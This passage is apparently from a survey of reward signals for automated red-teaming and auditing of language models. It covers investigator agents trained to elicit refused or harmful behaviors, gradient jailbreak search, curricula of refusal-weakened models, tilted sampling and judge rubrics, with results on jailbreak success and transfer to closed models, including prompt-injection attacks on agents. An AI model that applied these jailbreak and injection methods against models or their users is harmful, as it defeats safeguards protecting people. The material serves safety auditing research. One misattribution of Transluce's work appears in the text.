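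If the refusals are word for word the same and the judge sees only the response, the scores are identical and the investigator learns nothing. Showing the judge the prompt too, as in one of Li and colleagues' formulas, would break the tie, but the judge might then give a higher score because the prompt mentions the behavior. Whole-number scores like those of Bullwinkel and colleagues usually tie here, which wastes the group but avoids training on noise. An auditor who uses probabilities could avoid training on noise too, by discarding groups whose scores differ by less than the measured noise.

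String log-likelihood doesn't have this problem, because it can give different scores to two prompts that lead to the same refusal. Li and colleagues' two-stage method keeps this advantage, since it uses the judge only to choose the string.

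## Experiments that compare the two signals

### Finding the response before the prompt

Li and colleagues compared their two-stage method, which uses the judge only to choose a response, with a one-stage version that used DPO to train the investigator directly on the judge's score.

Li and colleagues created the goals from a dataset of ordinary conversations. They recorded the target model's response to each prompt, had GPT-4o mini write a question about the response, and had the target model answer the question. The investigator received only the question and the answer, and had to write a prompt whose response would lead the judge to give the same answer.

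| Source of the prompts | Judge's average log-probability of the desired answer |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.13 |
| One-stage DPO | −1.13 |
| Two-stage DPO | −0.70 |
| The original prompts | −0.77 |

If these figures cover the whole answer, the desired answer typically had a probability of 0.32 after supervised training or one-stage DPO, and 0.50 after two-stage DPO. Training directly on the judge's score therefore gained nothing over supervised training, even though that score was already a graded log-probability. The rarity of the desired answer probably doesn't explain this. An average can hide some very low scores, but an investigator that starts at 0.32 usually doesn't produce a group of attempts that all fail.

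One possible explanation for the gap is that DPO uses only the order of the scores, and many of its preferences between prompts with nearly equal judge scores may be wrong. But the two-stage method also used DPO, so this explains the gap only if judge scores rank prompts less reliably than string log-likelihoods do.

One reason to expect this is that a small change to a prompt usually shifts the log-likelihood of a fixed string only slightly, but can give the judge a completely different response. The target always output its most likely next token, and a different token early in the response can change everything after it. The investigator rarely writes the same prompt twice, so it has to learn which kinds of prompt work well, and a single response is noisy evidence of that.

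The noise can be put in numbers. Suppose the average scores of different kinds of prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and individual scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. If both follow a normal distribution, one score for each of two prompts picks the better kind with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_w}.$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.3$, this is 60%, so 40% of preferences would be wrong. The same noise would affect GRPO, but GRPO would give more weight to large differences, which are more often real.

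The two-stage method also splits the problem into easier parts. In the first stage, the model writes the response, so it controls every word the judge scores. In the second, the reward depends on every token of the chosen response. A one-stage investigator has to learn which response to aim for and how to elicit it at the same time, from a single number, and can influence the response only through the target.

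Or the two-stage version may have had more training. It used two models, and its investigator had already learned to recover prompts from responses. Li and colleagues describe the one-stage runs as early experiments, and they report one score per method, without the spread between runs. A fairer test would start both versions from the same investigator and give them the same amount of computation. It would also include a one-stage run with GRPO and another that averages the judge's score over several responses to each prompt.

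The two-stage prompts scored slightly better than the original ones, but the original prompts are a weak baseline because they weren't written to ask the investigator's question, which an investigator could simply ask directly. The method also trained on the same kind of judge score used to measure its success, so some of the gain may come from wording this judge favors.

Li and colleagues then used the two-stage method for their main rubric experiments. On common misconceptions, DPO raised the judge's average log-probability of "Yes" from −3.05 to −2.69, which makes the typical probability of "Yes" about 43% higher. The share of rubrics for which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded rose only from 81.7% to 83.7%. On aberrant behaviors, the log-probability rose from −1.23 to −0.80 and the success rate from 75.5% to 80.6%. Supervised training alone already succeeded on most rubrics within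 25 attempts, which left little room for a better reward to help. Li and colleagues report no one-stage run on either task.

### The propensity bound against the judge alone

*Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* (Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt, Transluce, September 2025) compares the propensity bound with a judge-only reward. Transluce trained investigators on 48 requests that the target, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, should refuse. One investigator's reward was the propensity bound, and another's was the partial credit that a six-criterion judge gave to the target's own responses. Transluce then tried both investigators' prompts on two closed models.

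| Model that received the prompts | Propensity bound | Judge only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, the trained target | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 26% |

The two rewards worked equally well on the target model used in training, so an auditor with only black-box access to such a model would have lost nothing by using judge verdicts.

The transfer results are harder to interpret. The bound did far better on GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse on Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-4.1 result is strong evidence against the idea that the bound transfers worse in general because it depends on one model's exact probabilities. Neither reward included any information about the two closed models, so an investigator that happens to settle on one style of prompt may do well on one and badly on the other, whichever reward it was trained with.

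A second pair of runs supports this reading. Transluce trained two more investigators with GPT-4.1 as an additional target, one with the bound and one without. Their results were nearly the same, so the 40-point gap disappeared once the reward included GPT-4.1's own responses. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so its part of the reward presumably came from the judge in both runs. For an auditor who wants prompts that work on a particular closed model, the choice of training targets seems to matter more than the choice between these two rewards.

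These are only a few runs, and later work found that results can vary widely between runs. In single-behavior experiments by Burzyński and colleagues, three runs with the same reward, target and behavior had success rates between 2% and 27% in one case and between 0% and 29% in another. An 8-point difference between single investigators, like the one on Claude Sonnet 4, could easily be due to chance. All three of Transluce's models date from 2025, so the transfer rates provide little evidence about current models.

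### A repeat with more runs

Burzyński and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with three runs per setting. Their targets were gpt-oss-120b (a larger model in the same family) and Google's Gemma 4 31B. In the joint experiments, they trained each investigator on eight behaviors and tested it on 39 others. In the single-behavior experiments, they trained a separate investigator for each behavior. They called a behavior rare if an investigator without reinforcement learning failed to elicit it from the target in about 5,100 attempts, but a version of the target with weakened refusals showed it readily.

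The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over runs and behaviors. An attempt succeeded only if it met every criterion in the judge's rubric.

| Training and target | Propensity bound | Judge only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight behaviors together, Gemma | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| Eight behaviors together, gpt-oss-120b | 62.8% | 56.4% |
| One rare behavior at a time, Gemma without reasoning | 2.4% | 0% |
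| One rare behavior at a time, Gemma with reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| One rare behavior at a time, gpt-oss-120b | 0.05% | 4.0% |
| One behavior at a time, gpt-oss-120b, with the behaviors that were rare on Gemma | 0.03% | 66.6% |

Joint training on gpt-oss-120b roughly reproduces Transluce's result, with the two rewards differing by 6 points on behaviors the investigators were not trained on. On Gemma, runs with the bound did much better than judge-only runs. Two of the three judge-only runs had almost no success, so the third, at about 21%, accounts for almost all of their 7% average. All three runs with the bound did well.

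The bound lost its advantage when training targeted one behavior at a time. On the four behaviors chosen for their rarity on Gemma, judge-only training against gpt-oss-120b reached 86%, 89% and 91% on three and exactly 0% on the fourth. Training with the bound reached at most 0.1% on any of them.

However, the training setup differed between the two rewards. The small investigator model often refused to write prompts for these tasks. For the judge-only runs, Burzyński and colleagues first trained it to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on a separate set of harmful requests from 91.8% to 1.6%. The runs with the bound started from the unmodified model, but they had the advantage that the researchers had tuned the bound's settings on a separate behavior before the main experiments. The last row of the table therefore compares two complete training procedures and doesn't isolate the effect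 of the reward.

The strict definition of success also doesn't count partial progress. On the four behaviors that were rare on gpt-oss-120b, training with the bound almost never produced a full success, but for three of them at least 86% of attempts met at least one of the six criteria. Judge-only training made no progress on three of the four. The judge's average score across all four was about 34 out of 100 with the bound and 13 with the judge alone, so the ranking of the two rewards depends on whether partial success counts.

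The combined bound they used, which takes the larger of the proposal's and the target's rewards, may favor partial success. Suppose the proposal writes a perfect response with a correction of −15, and the target's own response meets two of the six criteria. With their weight of 1.1 per point, the target's response scores about −74, so the investigator receives −15 (less the constant $\log 2$). If a better prompt raises the target's response to five of six criteria, the response scores about −19, and the investigator's reward doesn't change. That reward rises only if the proposal's response becomes more likely under the target or the target's own response scores higher than the proposal's.

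### Why the judge alone sometimes works

Transluce's September result conflicts with its earlier work on self-harm, in which judge-only rewards did much worse than the propensity bound.

Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt suggest that the 48 requests acted as a curriculum, in which an investigator could succeed on the easier ones first and apply what it learned to the harder ones. Even while every attempt at a hard behavior fails, the groups for easier behaviors still update the same investigator, which can make success on the hard behavior more likely. An investigator that trains only on a rare behavior has no easier behaviors to learn from.

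The rare behaviors in Burzyński and colleagues' experiments show how few successes the investigator might have to learn from. Zero successes in 5,120 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.06%. Even at that rate, less than 4% of 64-prompt groups would contain a full success, or about 15 groups in 400 training steps. At a tenth of that rate, the investigator could expect one or two such groups in the whole run.

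The joint experiments fit the curriculum explanation. With the judge alone as the reward, training failed completely on three of the four behaviors that were rare on gpt-oss-120b, but joint training did well on that target. Many of the behaviors on the list were easy to elicit from gpt-oss-120b without reinforcement learning, so a random choice of eight was likely to include some easy ones. On Gemma, joint training with the judge alone failed in two of three runs, possibly because fewer of the eight behaviors were easy enough to get training started.

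That evidence is indirect because the two targets differ in other ways and a high average over 39 behaviors could come mostly from the easy ones. The self-harm and September work also differed in more than the number of behaviors. 3Blue1Brown describes its investigators as trained to write realistic prompts, which rules out many prompts they could otherwise use against a refusal. The September judge also gave partial credit, which can provide a signal before the first full success.

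A direct test of the curriculum explanation would train judge-only investigators on one rare target behavior in three settings: alone, alongside seven easier behaviors, and alongside seven equally rare ones. Each investigator would make the same number of attempts at the target behavior and be scored only on that behavior. If the explanation is right, adding the easier behaviors should help and adding the equally rare ones shouldn't. If both help, the benefit comes from variety or from extra training. Repeating the experiment with a strict yes-or-no judge would show how much of the effect depends on partial credit.

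### Why the bound sometimes fails

The curriculum explanation was meant to account for the success of judge-only training. But the propensity bound depended on joint training even more, although it is a dense reward and should not require easier tasks to get training started. Results with the bound rose from near zero when training on single behaviors to more than 60% on unfamiliar behaviors after joint training.

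Burzyński and colleagues traced part of the problem to the investigator's own refusals. In 40 of their 48 single-behavior runs with the bound, the investigator never stopped refusing to write prompts, and none of those 40 produced a full success. The investigator learned to stop refusing in every joint run.

Two remedies were tried on one behavior. Starting from an investigator that no longer refused gave success rates of 7.8%, 0% and 0% in three runs, so refusal by the investigator does not fully explain the low success rates. Using groups of 256 prompts instead of 64 gave 0% in every run, although those runs had only 100 or 200 training steps instead of 400.

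The reward may have made the investigator less likely to attempt elicitation. When the investigator refuses, it receives about −110, because the target and proposal models respond similarly to its harmless text and the correction is close to zero. A real elicitation prompt scores no higher if the target refuses it and the proposal's perfect response has a correction of −150.

In this example, a real attempt increases the reward only when the correction is smaller than 110. Corrections of 110 or more are plausible for long responses, because Burzyński and colleagues counted every token. With corrections that large, GRPO would train on small random differences between the corrections for refusals.

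Joint training could solve this problem if some of the behaviors had smaller corrections. Attempts at those behaviors would get higher rewards than refusals, and an investigator that stopped refusing on them would probably stop on the others too. This explanation is untested, but an auditor could test it by restoring the 64-token cap from Transluce's implementation, which would make the corrections smaller, and checking whether single-behavior training then succeeds. The cap might also help explain why the bound worked for Transluce's self-harm investigators.

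### Replacing a fixed string with a judge's score

The experiments described so far all train an investigator. Geisler and colleagues instead search for a separate prompt for each request, using the target's gradients, which show how changes to the prompt affect the probability of a response. This requires more access to the target than training an investigator with either reward does. But the fixed-opening and judge-based searches used the same settings, which allows a clean comparison of their objectives.

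For $K$ responses to a prompt $x$ with judge scores $R(y_i)$, the judge-based search follows the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\right]\nabla_x \log p_m(y_i \mid x).$$

The bracket is each response's score minus the average score of the others. If three responses score 0, 0 and 1, their weights are −0.5, −0.5 and +1. A fixed-string objective is the special case with one response that never changes and always has a weight of 1.

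They tested both objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. The search methods were GCG, from Zou and colleagues, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats the prompt's tokens as continuous quantities during the search.

| Target | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
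| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The judge-based objective did better in all ten comparisons, although the 5-point gain on Llama 2 with PGD could be chance. In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. The PGD experiments used a different judge to guide the search, and the average gain was 16 points, compared with 25 for GCG. GCG and PGD differ in other ways too, but a gain of this size with separate judges for search and scoring suggests that most of the improvement is real.

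The score came from the judge's token probabilities. With $p_{\text{yes}}$ for the most likely form of "yes" and $p_{\text{other}}$ for the most likely alternative, it was

$$R(y) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{other}}}.$$

The judge's score is graded in principle, but Geisler and colleagues found that it was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it guided the search about as much as a plain verdict would. To get more guidance, they also had the judge score the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each response, which showed how early a response became harmful.

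An almost binary signal worked here because Geisler and colleagues kept the fixed affirmative response among the scored samples, and it guided the search while the target was still refusing. Once the target produced a successful response of its own, they added that too.

One experiment used GCG on Llama 3 8B to measure how much each kind of sample contributed to the success rate. The fixed opening alone gave a rate of 35%. Adding a randomly sampled response with its judge score gave 36%, and extending the fixed opening to match the length of the other samples gave 34%. Adding the most likely successful response found so far raised the rate to 56%, and adding the target's most likely response raised it to 73%. Judging randomly sampled responses therefore did little by itself. The first large gain came when the search could raise the likelihood of a response that the target had generated and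 the judge had accepted.

This is close to Li and colleagues' two-stage method, but they choose the response before the target has written anything, whereas this search updates its choice as it goes. In one run on Llama 3, the judge accepted a random sample at the seventh step and the target's most likely response at the seventeenth. The fixed opening grew more likely until then, and less likely afterwards as the search moved to other wordings.

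The starting response still matters when the target model resists attack. On the version of Llama 3 with an added defense, the judge-based objective succeeded on 23% of requests when it started from the fixed opening. It reached 50% only when it started from responses that had already succeeded on the undefended model, and that figure covers only the requests for which such a response existed. A string objective with openings chosen to suit the model reached 14%.

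## Making success more frequent during training

Geisler and colleagues used responses that had worked on an undefended model to give their search against the defended one a head start. An investigator can get a similar head start by first training on something easier than the final target. The judge and rubric stay the same, but the investigator succeeds often enough that the verdicts differ between attempts.

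### Adding up rewards from several targets

In its main September 2025 run, Transluce summed the rewards from five target models. If $w_m$ is the weight on target $m$ and $R_m(x)$ is the reward for that target's response to the prompt $x$, the investigator receives

$$R(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{5} w_m R_m(x).$$

A prompt that works only on the weakest target still earns some reward, so the investigator doesn't need to succeed on the strongest target to get a training signal.

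However, the investigator learns nothing from the sum about a target that refuses every prompt, because that target adds the same amount to every reward and GRPO subtracts the group's average. Even after the first success on a strong target, weaker targets can dominate the update. Suppose an investigator trains on one weak and one strong target with equal weights. In a group of 64 prompts, 32 work on the weak target, and one of those also works on the strong one. That prompt gets an advantage of +2.8, but the other 31 get +0.9 each, so the update mostly trains the investigator to succeed on the weak target. Giving the strong target five times the weight changes the advantages to +6.4 and +0.5.

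Summing rewards therefore relies on the assumption that what works on weaker targets will eventually work on the strongest. This seems to hold when the targets are close in difficulty. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained one attacker against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker succeeded about 86% of the time on those two and 90% of the time on a Qwen model it had not trained against.

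In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with a much wider gap. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. One of their baselines trains against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B and a frontier model at the same time. It never succeeded against either frontier model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

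### Weakened copies of one target

An auditor with access to the target's weights can create intermediate targets instead of looking for them. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) made three copies of a target with progressively weaker safety training and introduced them from weakest to strongest. Burzyński and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Curriculum of Models and compared it with the propensity bound and judge-only training.

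The easiest version is the copy with weakened refusals that also served as their proposal for the bound. If $W_0$ is the original weights and $\Delta W$ is the change from fine-tuning, the weights at level $k$ are

$$W_k = W_0 + \frac{k}{K}\,\Delta W, \qquad k = K, K-1, \dots, 0.$$

With $K = 5$, the investigator first trains against the version with the full change, then against versions with 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of it, and finally against the original. It moves to the next version when the average judge score of its latest group reaches 60 out of 100. When it trains on several behaviors at once, it moves through the versions separately for each behavior.

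Against this copy of Gemma, attempts to elicit each of the four rare behaviors succeeded at least about 13% of the time, so a group of 64 attempts would almost always contain both successes and failures.

The table shows the share of single attempts that fully succeeded against the original target. The rows for joint training cover the 39 behaviors that the investigators had not trained on.

| Training and target | Curriculum | Propensity bound | Judge only |
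|---|---|---|---|
| One rare behavior at a time, Gemma without reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| One rare behavior at a time, Gemma with reasoning | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| One rare behavior at a time, gpt-oss-120b | 45% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| One behavior at a time, gpt-oss-120b, with the behaviors that were rare on Gemma | 82% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| Eight behaviors together, Gemma | 44% | 60% | 7% |
| Eight behaviors together, gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 63% | 56% |

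The curriculum was the best of the three methods for single rare behaviors. It also worked without the anti-refusal training that the judge-only investigators received first. This may be because the target is weakened, so even if the investigator refuses most of the time, its few real attempts get high scores and GRPO can learn from them.

In the fourth row, the curriculum reached 71% on the one behavior where judge-only training had failed completely. It did slightly worse than judge-only training on the other three, which that training already elicited reliably. In joint training on gpt-oss-120b, where easier behaviors can themselves serve as a curriculum, the weakened copies made no clear difference.

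The steps between versions have to be small enough. In tests on one further behavior, all three runs with $K = 2$ reached the original target and then failed, while $K = 5$ and $K = 10$ worked well. Moving to the next version too early also caused failures. With a threshold of 20, one run in three failed before reaching the original target. Thresholds from 40 to 90 gave similar final scores, but 90 nearly doubled the training steps needed to reach the original target.

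Success rates on Gemma ranged from under 1% to 50% depending on the behavior. Without reasoning, at least 90% of attempts on each behavior met one or more of the six criteria, so most of the remaining failures were incomplete answers, not refusals. This makes sense given the curriculum, whose weakened copies differ from the original mainly in how often they refuse. Moving through them does little to teach the investigator to get a complete answer.

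A curriculum for a different kind of behavior would need copies weakened in a different way. For example, reducing refusals may not make a model more likely to state the misconception about veins, because nothing in that question would prompt a refusal. The auditor would have to fine-tune a copy to state the misconception readily, which requires examples of it.

### A sequence of different models

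This kind of fine-tuning isn't possible with closed models, but the auditor can still train against a series of other models. Yin and colleagues did this with a yes-or-no reward and only text access to the targets. They tested each attacker on 560 cases, with ten attempts per case.

| Training sequence | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna only | 0% | 0% |
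| GPT-4o mini, then Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, then Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, then Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The first three rows give success against Luna and the last three against Terra. Training on GPT-4o mini went well, but almost nothing the attacker learned there worked on Luna. An attacker trained on an easy target can therefore learn to exploit weaknesses that the next target doesn't have. Each sequence seems to have had only one training run, but the gap between 1.4% and 87.5% is probably too large to be due to chance.

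Yin and colleagues explain the difference by the share of groups that contain both a success and a failure. If $s(z)$ is the chance that one attempt at task $z$ succeeds, a group of $K$ attempts is informative with probability

$$\Lambda_K = \mathbb{E}_z\left[1 - (1 - s(z))^K - s(z)^K\right].$$

Before each stage, they try the current attacker on the next target without training it. If it ever succeeds, they go ahead with the stage. This test takes far less computation than a failed training run. However, an average success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If every task has a 1% success rate, about 47% of groups of 64 are informative. If 1% of tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, the average is the same but no group is informative. An auditor can count informative groups instead of relying on the average.

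The final attacker also worked on six models it had never trained against, with success rates of 22% to 95% within ten attempts. Other research on transfer is more mixed. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a strategy learned on Llama 3 70B and used on Mistral 7B kept 86% of the success rate of same-model training. That was probably a move from a harder target to an easier one, the reverse of what a curriculum needs. *Not All Turns Matter* found that attackers trained on stronger targets transferred better, but one trained on gpt-oss did well on Qwen and less well on Llama. An auditor choosing a target for the next stage has to measure success on it rather than rely on its general reputation for robustness.

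### Tilting the target's responses

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, change how they sample from the target but leave the target itself unchanged, whereas a curriculum changes the target's weights or replaces it. They built on Bloom, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model invents scenarios, plays the user and judges the target's replies.

At every step they compute the target's next-token probabilities twice, once normally and once with an added instruction to show the behavior. They then sample from

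$$q(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})^{\beta},$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $s$ is the instruction with a short opening in the same spirit, and $\beta$ is the strength of the tilt. In logarithms, this adds $\beta$ times the instructed log-probability to the ordinary one. At $\beta = 0$ it is ordinary sampling.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one leads toward the behavior. The target gives that token a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.95 when instructed. Tilted sampling chooses it 16% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 46% at $\beta = 1.5$ and 78% at $\beta = 2$. A token that the target would not normally write stays very unlikely, and a separate rule excludes any token whose normal probability is below 0.0001. The instruction never appears in the transcript the judge reads.

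Skapars and Manino compared this with other methods on one behavior, encouragement of self-harm, in Qwen3.5 4B. The judge's average rating is on a scale from 0 to 100%. The last column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability per token under the ordinary target.

| Method | Average rating | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 ordinary conversations | 51% | 27.5% |
| Search for messages that make a fixed response likely | 32% | 28.0% |
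| Search over replies, guided by the judge's probability of "Yes" | 51% | 21.6% |
| Revising the user's strategy after each score | 66% | 27.6% |
| Instructed target alone | 99% | 13.4% |
| Tilted sampling | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Tilted sampling with revised strategies | 100% | 40.0% |

Neither the string likelihood search nor the judge-token search did better than ordinary sampling with about the same computing time. Tilted sampling did far better, and the ordinary target assigned its replies higher probability than those from ordinary sampling. Across four small models and eight behaviors, the full method beat best-of-8 sampling in 30 of 32 cases.

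Tilting works only if the instruction has an effect. For self-harm, no method raised the average rating of Gemma 4 E4B above 50%, possibly because that model sometimes refuses even when told to show the behavior. Taking the second set of probabilities from a copy of Qwen with its refusals removed lowered the rating from 99.5% to 59%. A model that refuses less doesn't necessarily encourage self-harm unprompted. Tilting also requires the target's full next-token probabilities, which are usually available only for models with open weights.

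### Whether a tilted response is the target's own

Part of the high probability per token is an artifact of the formula, so the figure may overstate how easily the target could have written the tilted replies itself. Multiplying two similar distributions favors tokens that were already likely, whether or not they relate to the behavior. When Skapars and Manino raised the sampling temperature to offset this, the probability per token fell to 31.7% and the rating to 97.6%, both still above the ordinary figures.

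A more basic problem is that a reply can be more probable than any single ordinary reply while the elicitation probability remains extremely low. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence almost never occurs because there are so many others.

Skapars and Manino tested this more directly by counting how many ordinary replies it took for the best one to match the rating of a single tilted reply. Across six combinations of model and behavior, the count ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The target therefore shows these behaviors even without tilting. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a consistent result from repeated sampling. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for only 1.6% of the harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful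 response in 10,000 samples.

The same count shows why a tilted rating is a poor measure of frequency. Qwen and Gemma had almost the same ordinary rating for political bias, 28% and 27%, but matching a tilted reply took 63 samples from Qwen and 491 from Gemma. The successful ordinary replies also differed from the tilted ones, and tilting did not make these successful replies more likely than other ordinary replies. So tilted samples are examples of what the target can write, but they don't represent how it usually shows the behavior.

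This matters when auditors compare models. Ordinary sampling made Qwen look more than 30 points safer than Llama 3.2 3B on three behaviors, while the full method made them look equally unsafe. But two models can be equally easy to steer toward a behavior and still differ greatly in how often they show it on their own. Importance weights could correct the estimate. However, the rule that excludes improbable tokens would bias it downward, because some ordinary replies contain such tokens.

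An investigator that trains only on tilted replies could learn prompts that work on the tilted target but fail on the real one. The auditor could guard against this with a curriculum that starts with a high $\beta$ and lowers it to zero as the investigator improves. Skapars and Manino did not train an investigator, so this is untested.

### Predicting later success

In a long conversation, an auditor may have to wait many turns for a useful verdict. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) gives credit earlier by using the target's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, to predict where the conversation is heading.

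They treat an audit as a search through a tree of conversations. At each turn, a model playing the user proposes several messages, the target replies to each, and the search decides which branches to continue. A judge scores each exchange in the training conversations from 0 to 1, and the value of a conversation $s$ is

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s'), \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

where $r(s)$ is the judge's score for the latest exchange and $s'$ ranges over the continuations that the earlier audit tried. If three successive exchanges score 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the first two get credit for leading to the third. A second version replaces the maximum with the average.

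The value probe is a linear formula that estimates this number from the frozen target's activations at one layer, averaged over the latest exchange. Jao and Lampinen fitted a separate probe for each of 18 behaviors by regression.

The probe then guides a beam search for 12 turns. At each turn, the search tries two new messages from each of four branches and keeps the four best of the eight results. One comparison replaced the probe with Claude Opus 4.8, which was asked to forecast how strongly the target would show the behavior in the coming turns. Another chose the four branches at random. A third used Petri, an auditing tool in which the model playing the user decides when to go back and try again. The table gives the highest judge score reached in an audit, averaged over the behaviors.

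| Search | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, with the same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe (average) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe (maximum) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, judge's forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

(The Petri scores and the random score for the 4B model follow from the differences that Jao and Lampinen report.)

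Most of the improvement over Petri came from the beam search, since choosing branches at random already gained 0.15 to 0.24. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10. They did about as well as the judge's forecasts with much less extra computation, because the target computes the activations anyway, while the forecasts took 288 extra calls to Claude per audit. But only the forecasts work on a closed model, because they require just text.

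A probe needs examples of the behavior to learn from, and a well-behaved target produces few. To get more, Jao and Lampinen took conversations from audits of the 4B model, kept their judge scores, and ran the text through the larger models to collect their activations. Probes fitted this way matched those fitted on the larger models' own conversations to within about 0.01. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the probes reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. The early signs in a weaker model's conversations therefore seem to carry over within the Gemma family, but whether they carry over to other families is unknown.

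It is less clear that the probe predicts future behavior. The value it estimates includes the judge's score for the current exchange, so a probe that only detects behavior already under way would also rank branches fairly well. Jao and Lampinen tried only $\gamma = 0.9$. Comparing that probe with one using $\gamma = 0$, which ignores later exchanges, would show how much of the gain comes from prediction.

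Using a probe as an investigator's reward would also be riskier than using it to guide a search. The beam search only chooses among eight ordinary candidates at a time, while an investigator would train for hundreds of steps to raise the probe's estimate. It might learn to elicit the activations that usually precede the behavior without eliciting the behavior itself, so the final reward should still come from a judge that reads the target's response.

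## What auditing projects report about their judges

The mistakes of a judge that reads the target's response matter more when the behavior is rare. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the responses that show the behavior and 0.1% of those that don't. About 91% of its acceptances are correct if the target shows the behavior in 1% of its responses, but only about 9% are correct if the target shows it once in 10,000 responses. In the rarer case, an investigator trained on the judge's verdicts would earn most of its early rewards from the judge's mistakes, and training would make those mistakes more frequent.

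Several auditing projects that used judges at scale ran into this problem. Their accounts of it are based on observations of their own searches rather than controlled comparisons.

### Repairing a rubric while the search runs

*WeirdChat* catalogs behaviors from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The behaviors range from making up a name for the user to encouraging suicide. Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of search to find single prompts that trigger such behaviors. A white-box search, with access to the target's internals, evolved prompts step by step toward a chosen behavior. A black-box search generated and tested many prompts. The two searches differ in much more than the signal that guided them, so the catalog can't show whether a denser reward finds more behaviors.

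The judge was Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the six targets. An auditor could average its answers to the yes-or-no questions to give partial credit, but here they were used only to reach a verdict. Writing questions like these forces the rubric's author to decide borderline cases in advance. In one transcript, a Qwen model encourages a user to end his life, then later in the same response gives a crisis line number and asks him not to act on his thoughts. Whether the response encourages suicide at any point is a question with a clear answer, even though a judge asked for an overall impression might give it a middling score.

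A question can also be too broad, as with the early self-harm judge that accepted advice to apply ice to the skin. People often suggest holding ice to resist an urge to self-harm, so some accepted responses may have been attempts to help. This mistake might have affected few verdicts in ordinary use, but an automated search keeps whatever the judge accepts, and advice about ice is probably much easier to elicit than real encouragement of self-harm.

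Chowdhury and colleagues revised their rubrics in rounds. In each round, a person read transcripts that the search had found using the draft rubric and labeled whether each one showed the behavior. Where the judge disagreed with the person, a language model agent changed the rubric to match the human labels. They repeated this until the judge and the person agreed consistently.

This procedure is effective because of the choice of transcripts. With the judge from the first example, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain about one false acceptance, so a person could read all of them and learn almost nothing about the judge's weak points. Transcripts from the search contain many of the judge's mistakes, because the search has learned to exploit them. However, they probably contain few real instances of the behavior that the judge rejected. After several rounds of tightening, the rubric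 could miss some forms of the behavior, and an auditor would notice only by reading rejected responses too.

The same procedure could work during an investigator's training. Revising the rubric changes the reward partway through, but GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so it never compares old scores with new ones.

After the search, Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs. They needed new samples because a search selects prompts that have already succeeded, which makes their success rate look higher than it is. The estimates range from 1% to nearly always, and the lowest are the most sensitive to the judge's remaining mistakes. The catalog contains over 175,000 transcripts, or about 135 per pattern. If each pattern received about that many new samples, a rate of 1% would rest on one or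 two accepted responses.

Chowdhury and colleagues had a separate judge rank the entries by how surprising or dangerous they were, then converted the rankings into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. This separates a behavior's severity from whether it occurred. DeepSeek-V4-Flash clearly shows a behavior when it responds in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma, but that is less serious than encouraging suicide.

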